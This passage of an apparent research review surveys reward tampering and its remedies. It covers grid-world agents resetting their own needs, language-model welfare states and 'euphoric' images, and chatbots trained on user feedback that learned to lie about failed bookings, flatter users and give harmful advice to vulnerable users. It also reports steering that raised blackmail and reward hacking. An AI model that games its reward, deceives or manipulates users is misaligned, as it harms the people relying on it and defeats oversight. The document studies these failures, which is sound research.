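Without discounting, every drive value between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so the total reward is $D_0 - D_T$. Since $D_T$ can't be negative, the total is at most the starting drive, $D_0 = 0.75$. With discounting, the total is a weighted average of $D_0 - D_t$, the amount by which the drive has fallen since the start, over steps $t = 1$ to $T$. The weight is $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{t-1}$ for each step before the last and $\gamma^{T-1}$ for the last, and the weights add up to 1. None of these falls can exceed 0.75, so their average can't either. The button that resets all three needs sets the drive to 0, a value it could take anyway, so the same limit holds however often the agent presses it.

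An agent using Ring and Orseau's delusion box could receive the maximum reward at every step, indefinitely. The reset button can give at most 0.75 per episode, and finishing the task gives up to 1 more. Roland Pihlakas and Joel Pyykkö have proposed bounded, homeostatic objectives as a safer target because they weaken the incentive for extreme behaviour.

### What happened when agents could reset their needs

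Metoyer trained agents on two tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In DoorKey, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it must find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. Each run trained an agent for 2 million steps using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes near the end of training.

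Metoyer varied the growth rate and whether PPO normalised its prediction errors (rescaled them to a standard spread within each batch of experience). Runs with and without the button started from the same random seeds.

| Task | Growth rate | Normalisation | Solved without button | Solved with button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | on | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
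| DoorKey | 1/40 | on | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | on | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Across all the DoorKey settings, agents solved the task in 71 of 80 runs without the button and 2 of 80 with it. Agents trained on the task reward alone, with normalisation on, solved it in 11 of 20 runs. The internal reward therefore helped a lot at the slower growth rate when agents had to earn it, but did more harm than good when they could supply it to themselves.

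Agents with the button picked up the key in 73–92% of DoorKey episodes but opened the door in only 14–17%, and most episodes ran nearly to the time limit. When Metoyer replayed the trained agents on 200 layouts, their average drive was between 0.018 and 0.043, compared with 0.75 at the start. They collected 93–96% of the maximum possible internal reward.

### Why the ceiling didn't help

An agent that maximised its reward would have solved the task, because an agent that fails can earn at most 0.75 in an episode. For each of the 200 layouts, Metoyer found the shortest solution and calculated what an agent would earn by pressing the button once or twice along the way. The lowest reward for any DoorKey layout was 1.46. The trained agents earned about 0.7.

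So an incentive analysis like Everitt and colleagues' would correctly find that the best policy tampers a little and then does the job. The agents failed because PPO never found that policy. Metoyer's comparison shows a large gap, although he made it after the experiments, on sampled layouts, and for an agent that sees the whole grid, whereas the real agents saw only a 7 × 7 patch.

The agents' policies stayed close to random when the button was available, so it would also be misleading to say that they learned to tamper. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices, and its maximum for seven actions is 1.946. The median entropy was between 1.84 and 1.94 with the button, and between 0.07 and 1.14 without it. An agent choosing at random would press the button on 14% of steps. The trained agents pressed it on 6–10% of steps at the slower growth rate and on 19–27% at the faster rate.

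Metoyer's explanation is that a nearly random agent already gets almost all of the available internal reward. The formulas support this. With a growth rate of 1/160, an agent that pressed at random would hold its average drive at about 0.01 after the first press, so it would have little left to gain from the needs. It could still learn from the internal reward, but mostly about when to press. Reaching the goal earned a much larger reward but happened rarely, and the frequent small rewards for pressing may have outweighed it in each batch.

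This account is untested, though the training logs are consistent with it. In 79 of 80 DoorKey runs, the agent reached the goal at least once, typically within the first 27,000 steps. Of the 77 runs that later failed, only 7 had partly learned the task first. In the other 70, the agent reached the goal by chance but didn't learn to return to it. Metoyer used a single PPO configuration, and a different one, such as one that rewards random exploration less, might change the result.

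Neither of the main views fully describes these agents. They had no incentive to neglect the task, and most didn't press the button unusually often. The reinforcement view comes closer, because on that view training depends on what the agent happens to do and when reward arrives, and need not find the best policy.

### Putting a price on the button

Metoyer then charged the agent for each press, in DoorKey with the slower growth rate and normalisation on:

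| Cost per press | Runs solved | Share of steps spent pressing (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

Some arithmetic suggests why the change came between penalties of 0.01 and 0.1 per press. If an agent presses every 16 steps, each need is at about 0.1 when it presses, so a press earns roughly 3 × 0.1² = 0.03. This is more than the 0.01 penalty but less than the 0.1 penalty. Even with the 0.1 penalty, agents learned more slowly than with no button, and 7 of the 20 pressed at least once per episode.

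The remedy depends on detecting every press. The program that ran this grid world could detect each press as it happened, but the agent in Uesato and colleagues' experiment with movable blocks escaped a similar penalty by moving the blocks gradually.

### The predictions that failed

Metoyer wrote down predictions before most of the experiments, and 9 of the 23 hypotheses turned out wrong. In one of those 9, Metoyer expected that with a penalty of 0.1 for pressing, 17 of 20 agents would keep pressing and only 3 would solve the task.

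Several other predictions concerned proxy gaming, in which the agent repeatedly drops and picks up the key. In DoorKey, no agents did this when needs grew at a rate of 1/160, but 9 of 20 did at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. Metoyer used a formula based on the growth rate, the discount factor and the size of the reward to estimate how tempting the habit would be. Lowering the discount factor should have cut the number of agents doing it to at most 2 of 10, but 7 of 10 still did. Metoyer also expected the habit to appear in KeyCorridor, where agents developed it early in training and then lost it. In DoorKey, the habit disappeared when normalisation was off, which nobody had predicted.

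The habit didn't benefit the agents. In replays of agents trained with very fast-growing needs, internal reward averaged between −1.54 and −1.27 per episode, because one need stayed low while the other two filled up. Some agents gamed even though the ceiling had also removed the incentive to do so.

Agents whose needs never refilled learned as fast as agents whose needs did, contrary to another of Metoyer's predictions. The benefit therefore probably came from rewarding the agent once for each useful step, such as picking up the key, and a plain checklist of those steps might have worked as well as homeostasis.

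### A reward found by search

Metoyer had designed that reward by hand. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) uses an automated search instead. Each candidate reward has four needs, relieved by a new view, a pick-up, a drop, and a change to a door or box. Each need has a weight, an amount of relief and a refill rate, for a total of twelve numbers. One search method repeatedly shifted its sampling towards candidates that had done well, and the other sampled at random. Each method tried 120 candidates, training agents on DoorKey and a second task, UnlockPickup. Metoyer published the plan for the search and the final tests before any search results existed.

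The score for a run is its curve area, the average success rate over the whole of training. On a harder version of KeyCorridor that neither search had used, the results were:

| Reward added to the task reward | Curve area | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004 | 0 of 20 |
| Bonus for new views | 0.064 | 0 of 20 |
| Best from random search | 0.298 | 0 of 20 |
| Best from guided search | 0.457 | 4 of 20 |
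| Hand-designed, from the first study | 0.768 | 20 of 20 |

The reward found by guided search carried over to a new task. The hand-designed reward did better, but on this task it counted only picking up the key and opening the locked door, so it contained information about the solution. On UnlockPickup, where it contained no such information, the hand-designed reward scored 0.073 and the searched reward scored 0.349.

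Metoyer then trained new agents on DoorKey with the searched reward and a free reset button. The curve area fell from 0.829 without the button to 0.136 with it. Other agents with no internal reward reached 0.286. Metoyer had used the reward's formula to predict a collapse, because pressing the button at the start of an episode gave a reward of 0.64. As in the first study, the agents ended up pressing the button less often than chance, on about 8% of steps.

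The exploit never occurred during the search, so the search couldn't select against it. Metoyer recommends including such exploits in future searches, but that might not be enough for this family of rewards, because a function that rewards relieving a need will usually reward resetting it too.

Both studies are small experiments by one author, using simple grid worlds and one learning algorithm. They show that capping the reward doesn't guarantee safety, but not how often a capped reward would fail in other settings.

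### Welfare-like states in language models

Developers don't usually give a language model a list of needs that grow. But researchers have found internal states in language models that work somewhat like a measure of how well things are going for the model, and some now propose training on them. They call this functional welfare, a term that leaves open whether the model feels anything.

The term "functional welfare" has two established uses. One refers to a model's internal representation of how well it is doing relative to its goals. The other, used in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* newsletter, refers to behaviour that would indicate good or bad welfare in beings with clear moral status. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) combines them, defining a model's functional welfare as the welfare-like behaviours and dispositions that vary with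 its representation of its own progress. Under this definition, a model that registers failure qualifies only if it also responds with such behaviour, for example by writing despairing messages, giving up or cheating.

Most of the strong evidence that such states affect behaviour comes from steering, in which researchers add a chosen pattern to the model's internal activity while it runs. Jhaveri and colleagues cite work by Sofroniew and colleagues in which steering a model towards desperation raised its blackmail rate in a test scenario from 22% to 72%, and its reward hacking rate from 5% to 70%. When Tagliabue, Dung and Berg steered models along a direction associated with pain, harmful choices rose from 0–4% of trials to 25–75%. Naturally occurring states seem to be weaker, since without steering, a context that activated the same direction never led the model to choose the harmful option.

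*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) tested whether a positive or negative internal state can influence a model's later choice without showing up in the text. A model wrote short passages about two meaningless places, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". The researchers then had it reread the finished conversation, and steered it towards a positive or negative state only during the turns about one zone. They then turned the steering off and asked which zone it would like to continue in. The text was identical in every condition, so any difference in the choice had to come from the model's stored internal activity. In five of seven open models, positive steering made the model more likely to choose the steered zone, and stronger steering had a larger effect.

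This doesn't settle whether the model was recording a state of its own. The effect was about the same size when the passages described another person's visit, and it also appeared in predictions about what a third person would choose. The model seems to have stored the information as a property of the zone.

### Training on functional welfare

Jhaveri and colleagues argue that developers should test models in different welfare states, monitor those states, and adjust them in post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. They propose keeping a model within a moderate range rather than making it as happy as possible, because low states may lead to cheating or giving up, and high ones to flattery and excessive compliance.

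Critics doubt that anyone could tell whether this worked. Xiao and colleagues point out that the same training produces both the model and the signs of its welfare, so developers can create or remove those signs through ordinary choices. Jhaveri and colleagues answer that functional welfare is useful only if it predicts behaviour that outsiders can observe. They say that if training removes one sign and leaves everything else unchanged, there was no robust state to begin with, but if it changes all the dispositions together, it has changed the model's functional welfare.

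They still worry about an intermediate case, in which training suppresses the expression of distress but leaves the tendency to misbehave. Expression is easy to change. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders removed the frustration that Google's Gemma model expressed by training it on a few hundred pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Self-reports can also differ from internal measurements. *A J space based metric for model valence* finds that Gemma 3 4B's reports are more positive than an internal signal suggests, and that Mistral Small 24B's are more negative.

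Jhaveri and colleagues propose three tests. The first checks whether several indicators, such as self-reports, internal measurements and the tone of the model's replies, change together. The second checks whether the state predicts behaviour in situations unlike the one that produced it. The third compares the original and retrained models on the same conversation history. Without this control, the retrained model might seem calmer only because its history contained its own calmer replies.

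They tried the tests on Gemma 3 27B by repeatedly rejecting its answers. On ordinary requests, four rejections raised its frustration score from 0.33 to 4.58 on a 0-to-10 scale, as rated by another model. All the indicators moved towards distress, but which situation looked worst depended on the indicator, so the first test gave only partial support for a single underlying state.

In the second test, the model received seven rejections or seven neutral replies and then had a chance to break a rule. It broke the rule 65% of the time after rejections and 49% after neutral replies. Nearly all of the increase came from opening a forbidden answer key. Probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, helped predict which conversations would end in rule-breaking, but the frustration visible in the model's replies did not. A developer who trained only on the tone of the replies would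 therefore be targeting the less informative measure.

But the evidence for a causal link is mixed. Steering the model towards desperation slightly reduced its rule-breaking, about as much as steering it in a random direction did. However, the researchers used only weak steering.

### Did the retrained models change or only sound calmer?

The researchers retrained Gemma in several ways. In one, it learned from 6,000 of its own correct maths solutions, narrated calmly or neutrally, along with 1,500 examples of finding and fixing a mistake. In another, it learned a joyful character. In a third, it read invented documents that presented failure as a normal part of long projects. The table shows how each version differed from the original when both continued the same histories of seven rejections:

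| Training | Judged frustration | Frustration probe | Rule-breaking | Extra rule-breaking caused by rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm solutions and error-fixing | −1.47 | −0.42 | −18.5 points | −3.8 points (unclear) |
| Neutral solutions and error-fixing | −0.68 | −0.31 | −16.3 points | +2.0 points (unclear) |
| Joyful character | −2.02 | −0.66 | −29.2 points | −12.5 points |
| Documents about failure | −1.19 | −1.07 | −39.1 points | −18.7 points |

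Probe scores are in standard deviations, and rejection had raised the original model's score by 1.21. Every trained version had lower probe scores and broke fewer rules, so training had changed more than tone. But tone does seem to account for part of the drop in judged frustration (first column), because the calm solutions lowered it about twice as much as the neutral ones, while rule-breaking differed little between the two.

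The last column matters most for the claim that training changed how the model responds to failure. The two kinds of narrated solutions improved the model's behavior in general, including after neutral conversations, but had no clear effect on the harm done by rejection. The joyful character and the documents reduced that harm, but both made the model worse at noticing mistakes. The joyful version caught 24.5% of planted errors, compared with 40.5% for the original. The version trained on documents repaired fewer faulty solutions and wrongly flagged more correct ones.

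*Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* anticipates this trade-off, arguing that a successful intervention must shift several channels together without damaging the model's ability to register success or failure, and that these aims tend to conflict. It considers training on invented documents the most promising method, but the result for Gemma makes that less convincing. A model that is calmer because it no longer notices its errors resembles an agent that has reset its needs without opening the door.

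The third test also has a weakness. Researchers fit the probes to the original model, and retraining may change how the model encodes its states. A lower reading could then mean only that the probe no longer fits, as in Everitt and colleagues' example of an agent that switches to another code for its beliefs. Measuring actual rule-breaking as well as internal readings guards against this.

A harder problem is that none of these versions was trained on the welfare measurements. If developers trained on a probe or a self-report, training would favour anything that improved the reading, including masking. The tests would then be informative only if developers kept some measurements out of training.

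Even an accurate measurement of welfare might not be of the model's own welfare. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, says in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* (Gioino, 2026) that it is unclear whether a model's apparent feelings are its own or belong to a character it is playing. Training could make the character more contented without benefiting the model, if anything can benefit the model.

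### Pictures that raise the score

Researchers at the Center for AI Safety have raised models' measured welfare directly. They asked models to choose between two experiences at a time and used the choices to score how much a model prefers each one. They then started with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusted its pixels in whatever direction raised the score. A pathwise gradient steers a policy towards a scorer's errors in much the same way. The resulting images, which the Center calls "euphorics", look like static to people, but models describe them as kittens, smiling families and gardens.

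The images also improved the models' self-reports and the tone of their writing, although the researchers had optimised only for choices. The researchers take this agreement between measures as evidence that the measures share a common source. *AI Wellbeing* also reports in its abstract that euphorics don't reduce the models' capabilities.

That may be right, but it exposes a weakness in Jhaveri and colleagues' first test. A picture of static moved several indicators together, though the model made no progress on any goal. Agreement among indicators can therefore show that a state is real in the functional sense without showing that anything has gone better. If a model were rewarded for its measured welfare and could choose its own inputs, showing itself such a picture would be input tampering.

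Some models return to these images when given the choice. In a test with four unlabelled options, one of which led to euphoric images, three Qwen models picked that option in 61–82% of 100 rounds, compared with 25% expected by chance, according to *AI "Euphorics" Experiments* (2026). Models were also more willing to comply with unsafe requests when promised another euphoric image, usually by less than five percentage points. An image made for one model had little effect on others.

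Berg and Kaiser found a different pattern when they let the open model OLMo-2-32B steer itself. They applied an unexplained "adjustment" to its internal activity, let it observe its own writing, and gave it tools to apply or remove the adjustment. The model often removed negative steering, and more often when it was stronger. But it showed no tendency to give itself positive steering, which a simple wireheading agent would do.

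The two results are compatible. The researchers had optimised the euphoric images to win choices, so it isn't surprising that models kept choosing them. Berg and Kaiser instead built their steering from ordinary passages about contentment and relief. OLMo's behaviour looks more like relieving a need than seeking euphoria, but Metoyer's agents were also relieving needs, and doing so was enough to keep them from learning the task.

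## Do signals of human wellbeing teach agents to manipulate people?

Metoyer's agents could press a button to reset their own needs. An assistant trained on a person's ratings, moods or later choices has no such button, but its conversations can change what the person believes, feels and wants, and what people report depends on all three. The assistant can therefore raise its reward by improving someone's life or by changing how that person judges their life.

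Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this by letting the reward function change during the interaction. At each step $t$ the person has a cognitive state $\theta_t$, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. A system that learns from live reactions maximises

$$R_{\theta_1}(x_1) + R_{\theta_2}(x_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_H}(x_H)$$

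where $x_t$ is what happens at step $t$, $H$ is the number of steps, and each step counts for whatever the person thinks of it at the time. In their example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob objects at first, so the first exposure scores −100. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further exposure at +100. The running total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, so the best policy over any period longer than two steps is to convert him.

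Scoring everything by Bob's original preferences would protect him, but the same rule can harm other people. A therapy chatbot that scores its replies by what a client believed at the start will go on encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that the client would otherwise have come to question. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whether a person's earlier or later judgment counts. Each rule either rewards some undesirable influence or makes the agent too cautious to be much use. Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same numbers can describe a situation where the influence seems welcome, so the mathematics alone isn't enough to tell manipulation from good teaching.

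### When an agent can rig what it learns

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a precise condition for this problem. The agent in the paper learns its goal while pursuing it. After a complete history $h$ of actions and observations, the learning process assigns each candidate reward function $R$ a probability, $P(R \mid h)$.

The process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment $\mu$ settle which function is right, and the agent's history only provides evidence about those facts:

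$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

A weaker property concerns averages. Take the reward function the agent should expect to end up with if it follows policy $\pi$:

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\,R$$

The process is unriggable if this average is the same for every policy at every point in the interaction. Otherwise it is riggable, and the agent can shift its own goal towards one that is easier to achieve.

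Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. The reverse isn't always true, but Armstrong and colleagues prove that for any unriggable process, they can construct an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward functions if they may enlarge the set of possible environments.

Their running example is a child who chooses a career by asking one parent and accepting the answer. Banking is easy and pays a reward of 10, while medicine is hard and pays 1. Whether the child can rig the process depends on what the parents would say:

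| What the parents would say | Expected reward, asking mother | Expected reward, asking father | Type of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "banker" or both "doctor", equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each answers independently, 50% "banker" | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

In the first row, the child learns a fact that was already true before asking. In the second row, the parents may disagree, in which case the child's choice of whom to ask decides the career, but the child can't predict which career it will be. In the third row, the child knows both answers beforehand and chooses the career by choosing which parent to ask.

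Now suppose that asking the mother carries a penalty of 1, whichever career is right. Asking her is then the worse choice whether the child should become a banker or a doctor. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a grid version of the problem. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned to ask neither. By staying uncertain, it could count half the banker's reward and score 4.9 after a small penalty for moving, although its true reward was −0.1. A wellbeing assistant might likewise avoid asking a question if the answer would make its job harder.

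An agent can still exploit an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess agent plays white or black. The agent is rewarded for winning, and it can swap the two colors' rewards before the toss. Swapping leaves each reward function equally likely, so their average doesn't change. But the agent will always swap, because it is then rewarded for losing, which is much easier.

The paper's remedy is to define the agent's goal by a counterfactual. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write down and put in an envelope in an hour's time can write the note itself. It gains nothing by doing so if its goal is the reward that people *would have* written had they never switched it on. For an assistant, this would mean judging its work by the standards its user would have had without it. The researchers could calculate the counterfactual in a small grid, but for a real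 person it is as hard to observe as the unmanipulated preferences that Kumar and colleagues use as their standard. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that a learning process which people can modify while the agent runs "will almost certainly be riggable".

### What simulated users taught a chatbot

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models learn to exploit such openings. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

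Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model learned to tell users that their booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed, since they couldn't see the error. When users were unsure about trying something harmful, it left out the drawbacks. In therapy-style chats, it encouraged users who wanted to use drugs or steal and would reward it for being supportive.

The researchers then made most of the therapy users reward sound advice instead. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from details in the conversation and gave harmful advice almost only to them. Because it could tell users apart, it could please this group without losing approval from the other 98%. Having a large majority of sensible raters therefore does little to protect the vulnerable minority.

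Two safeguards largely failed. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training examples, barely reduced the harmful behaviour. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the trained model switched from lying about bookings to the subtler deception of talking users out of them, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

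Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change, and the added safety data improved some scores but did not remove the harm. When the researchers asked the model to reason privately in writing, it nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing. Such reasoning is therefore poor evidence that a model is serving anyone's welfare.

These users were simulated, and the researchers accept that some of the settings were unrealistic. Also, most of what the model learned was proxy gaming, because it exploited weaknesses the users already had. The experiment doesn't show a model reshaping someone's values over months so that they give higher ratings.

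### What real users reward

Studies from 2025 and 2026 use feedback from real people and mostly find milder behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes how Meta trained a chatbot partly to attract heart reactions. In a live test, the most heavily trained version got 28% more hearts than the baseline, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. Hearts often come at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model learned to say "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.72%, and sometimes said goodbye to users who had only just said hello. This is proxy gaming without manipulation, although the number of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship advice and companionship, where manipulation would matter most.

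Developers of Meta's social chatbots ran into the same problem. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of eight versions released after launch increased how widely or deeply people engaged. With the other, version 12, depth of engagement fell by 2.9%, even though the reward model preferred its replies to the previous version's 70.7% of the time on conversations from real users. On internal conversations, the rate was only 43.7%. The team now treats a preference rate above 65% as a warning. Because the models that predicted users' reactions were noisy, the team used two of them only to select training examples and relied mainly on trained annotators for reward. The target was engagement, so the reported gains don't show that anyone was better off.

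*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, provides direct evidence that people reward harmful influence. The researchers looked for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgments or lead the user to act against their values. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations. But in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

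The ratings were also above average where users seemed to have already adopted a false belief. They were well below average where users had acted on the assistant's words or judgments and the conversation showed signs of harm, often including regret. People can report harm in their ratings only if they notice it, so those who don't realize they have been misled have no reason to complain.

This evidence is observational, so it can't show how the same people would have rated a better reply. Raw feedback also doesn't pass straight into training. Sharma and colleagues had a model write 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, and used a standard Anthropic reward model to choose among them. Selecting more strongly for higher scores from the reward model changed the rate of disempowering replies little. So that reward model didn't substantially reduce the problem,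 or amplify it as the thumbs data might suggest.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and had concluded by 27 April that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

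OpenAI's update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked useful separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift toward flattery. This was an early assessment of several simultaneous changes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

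OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem during its review. The model did well on automated tests of its behaviour, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured flattery. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to randomly chosen users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well.

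The A/B test was a weak check because OpenAI's usual measures for these tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal it had just added to training. If people overrate flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and testing. OpenAI's first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully allowed for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI later committed to adding tests for flattery and blocking releases over behavioural concerns even when the A/B results look good.

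### The case for rewarding long-run wellbeing

If short-term feedback is the problem, an obvious answer is to collect feedback later. Anderson and colleagues argue in an August 2026 position paper that providers should offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode optimised for long-term wellbeing. They propose it for personal matters such as relationships and hard decisions, and would keep ordinary preference training as the default for tasks like coding.

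They give the example of someone who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, but repeating it for weeks can lead the person to put off looking honestly at the situation. Ratings of single replies won't penalise that repetition.

The proposed measures include follow-up questions days or weeks later about regret, clarity and progress towards the person's goals. For studies, Anderson and colleagues suggest established questionnaires such as the PERMA Profiler, which measures several aspects of flourishing, and the Satisfaction with Life Scale. They describe three ways to turn such outcomes into training signals:

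- The cheapest is to score each reply for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective.
- A costlier option is to train a model to predict how a conversation will eventually turn out, and use its predictions as reward along the way.
- The most expensive is to compare whole conversations by their eventual results, for instance preferring those that led to less regret.

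The best experimental support for later judgments comes from Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*. They argue that someone who rates advice immediately is rating a guess about how things will turn out, and that the adviser's own words can make that guess too optimistic. In their method, a language model simulates the user's decision and its consequences before an evaluator rates the advice. They trained one shopping chatbot this way and another on immediate ratings, using simulated evaluators for both, then tested the chatbots with 200 people.

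| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

Customers rated the two chatbots almost equally at the end of the chat, so these immediate ratings could not have revealed which chatbot was misleading them. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the customer needed.

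The result doesn't carry over fully to wellbeing. A chatbot can't change a television's resolution, so the later rating depends on a fact outside its control. But when a person reports next month on how their life is going, the assistant may have spent that month influencing the answer.

### What a longer horizon adds

An invented example shows how waiting can fix one problem and create another. An assistant can help a user, flatter them, or persuade them to expect less from life. Helping leads to a rating of 0.6 every week. Flattery earns 0.8 in the first week and 0.3 afterwards, once the user has lived with the results. Lowering the user's expectations is unwelcome at first and earns 0.3, but after that the user rates the same disappointing life at 0.8. The average ratings are:

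| Weeks counted | Helping | Flattery | Lowering expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

Helping scores highest only in the second row. Counting only the final survey doesn't fix this, because at week ten lowering expectations still scores 0.8 and helping scores 0.6. One-step training such as MONA would remove the reward for lowering expectations but would leave flattery with the highest score.

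The general pattern matches the analysis by Carroll and colleagues, who report that, under weak conditions, maximising people's reactions over a long enough period always creates some incentive to influence them. Shortening the period can create other kinds of incentives. Experiments haven't yet shown how strongly trained models respond to these incentives. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps and saw no clear increase in harm over conversations of one or two steps, but their training was too unstable at that length for the result to be reassuring.

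A long relationship also gives an assistant more information it could use to manipulate someone. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for training on individual preferences, but accepts that a system that knows someone's values and emotional weaknesses could tailor its persuasion to them. It could also gradually change what the person wants while appearing only to help them get it.

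Progress towards a person's own goals is riggable in Armstrong and colleagues' sense if the assistant can affect the goals, though it may seem a safer measure than mood. Suppose a user is torn between writing a novel and keeping a tidier flat. An assistant rewarded for progress will do better if the user settles on the flat, just as the child did better by asking the mother. Recording the goals in advance and scoring only those would remove this incentive, but it would also hold people to aims they may have good reason to drop.

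Anderson and colleagues take the charge of paternalism seriously, so they want users to stay free to change their goals. Their design lets users choose the assistant's role: a concierge who carries out requests, a collaborator who thinks things through, or a coach who challenges them. When the assistant disagrees, it must briefly explain why, citing the user's stated goals or the evidence, and the user can overrule it. These rules help to distinguish legitimate influence from manipulation, since the user has asked for a coach and can see the coach's reasons. They offer less protection against small nudges that the assistant doesn't present as disagreement.

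Delay also makes training harder. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that when an outcome arrives weeks later, it is difficult to work out which replies contributed to it. The measures on their list that are easier to collect use a prediction of wellbeing instead, and a model can learn to exploit errors in that prediction. An assistant scored for inviting users to see another person's perspective could learn to add such an invitation to every reply, whether or not it helped.

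### Evaluation first

The strongest reply to these worries is that developers needn't train on the delayed measures straight away. Anderson and colleagues suggest using follow-ups for evaluation first, and for training only where researchers have validated them. If a result never enters training, the assistant gets no reinforcement for influencing it. StayWell already kept its questionnaires out of training. In the GPT-4o case, a follow-up about regret would at least have differed from the measure the update was trained to raise.

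Evaluation also creates some selection pressure if developers keep whichever version scores best, as in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. A check that occasionally blocks a bad release creates much less of this pressure than a score used to pick the winner of every round.

Meta's heart reactions illustrate why validation is difficult. The researchers had good reason to trust the signal before training on it. People who gave a larger share of hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week. Across ten model versions, none of them directly trained to attract hearts, the reward model's scores also correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. The needless goodbyes appeared once the chatbot was trained to raise that score. Because of Goodhart's law, researchers would have to validate a wellbeing measure again after training on it,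 using outcomes they had kept out of the reward. Pedrielli proposes reserving some welfare channels for this purpose.

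## Does separating or freezing the scorer stop the gaming?

Reserving some welfare channels keeps part of the measurement out of training, and the separation view uses the same idea to protect the reward. Researchers have separated or frozen scorers in systems simpler than the one Pedrielli proposes. Their results suggest that separation can stop an agent from setting its own score but does little about errors in the score.

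### When a model grades its own work

Africa and Ting begin by proving when manipulating a measurement beats doing the task. Their agent gets a reward between 0 and 1 that depends only on what a measuring process reports. Task actions can change the report only by changing the world, while a manipulating action changes it directly. The proof makes three assumptions:

- Manipulation always earns an expected reward of 1.
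- No task action earns an expected reward above some limit $r_{\text{task}}$, which is below 1.
- The agent can manipulate the report in every state.

An agent that always manipulates earns 1 at every step, for a total of $1/(1-\gamma)$, the most that any policy can earn. An agent that starts with a task action earns at most $r_{\text{task}}$ at that step and at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ afterwards. Manipulating is therefore better by at least

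$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \left(r_{\text{task}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) = 1 - r_{\text{task}} > 0$$

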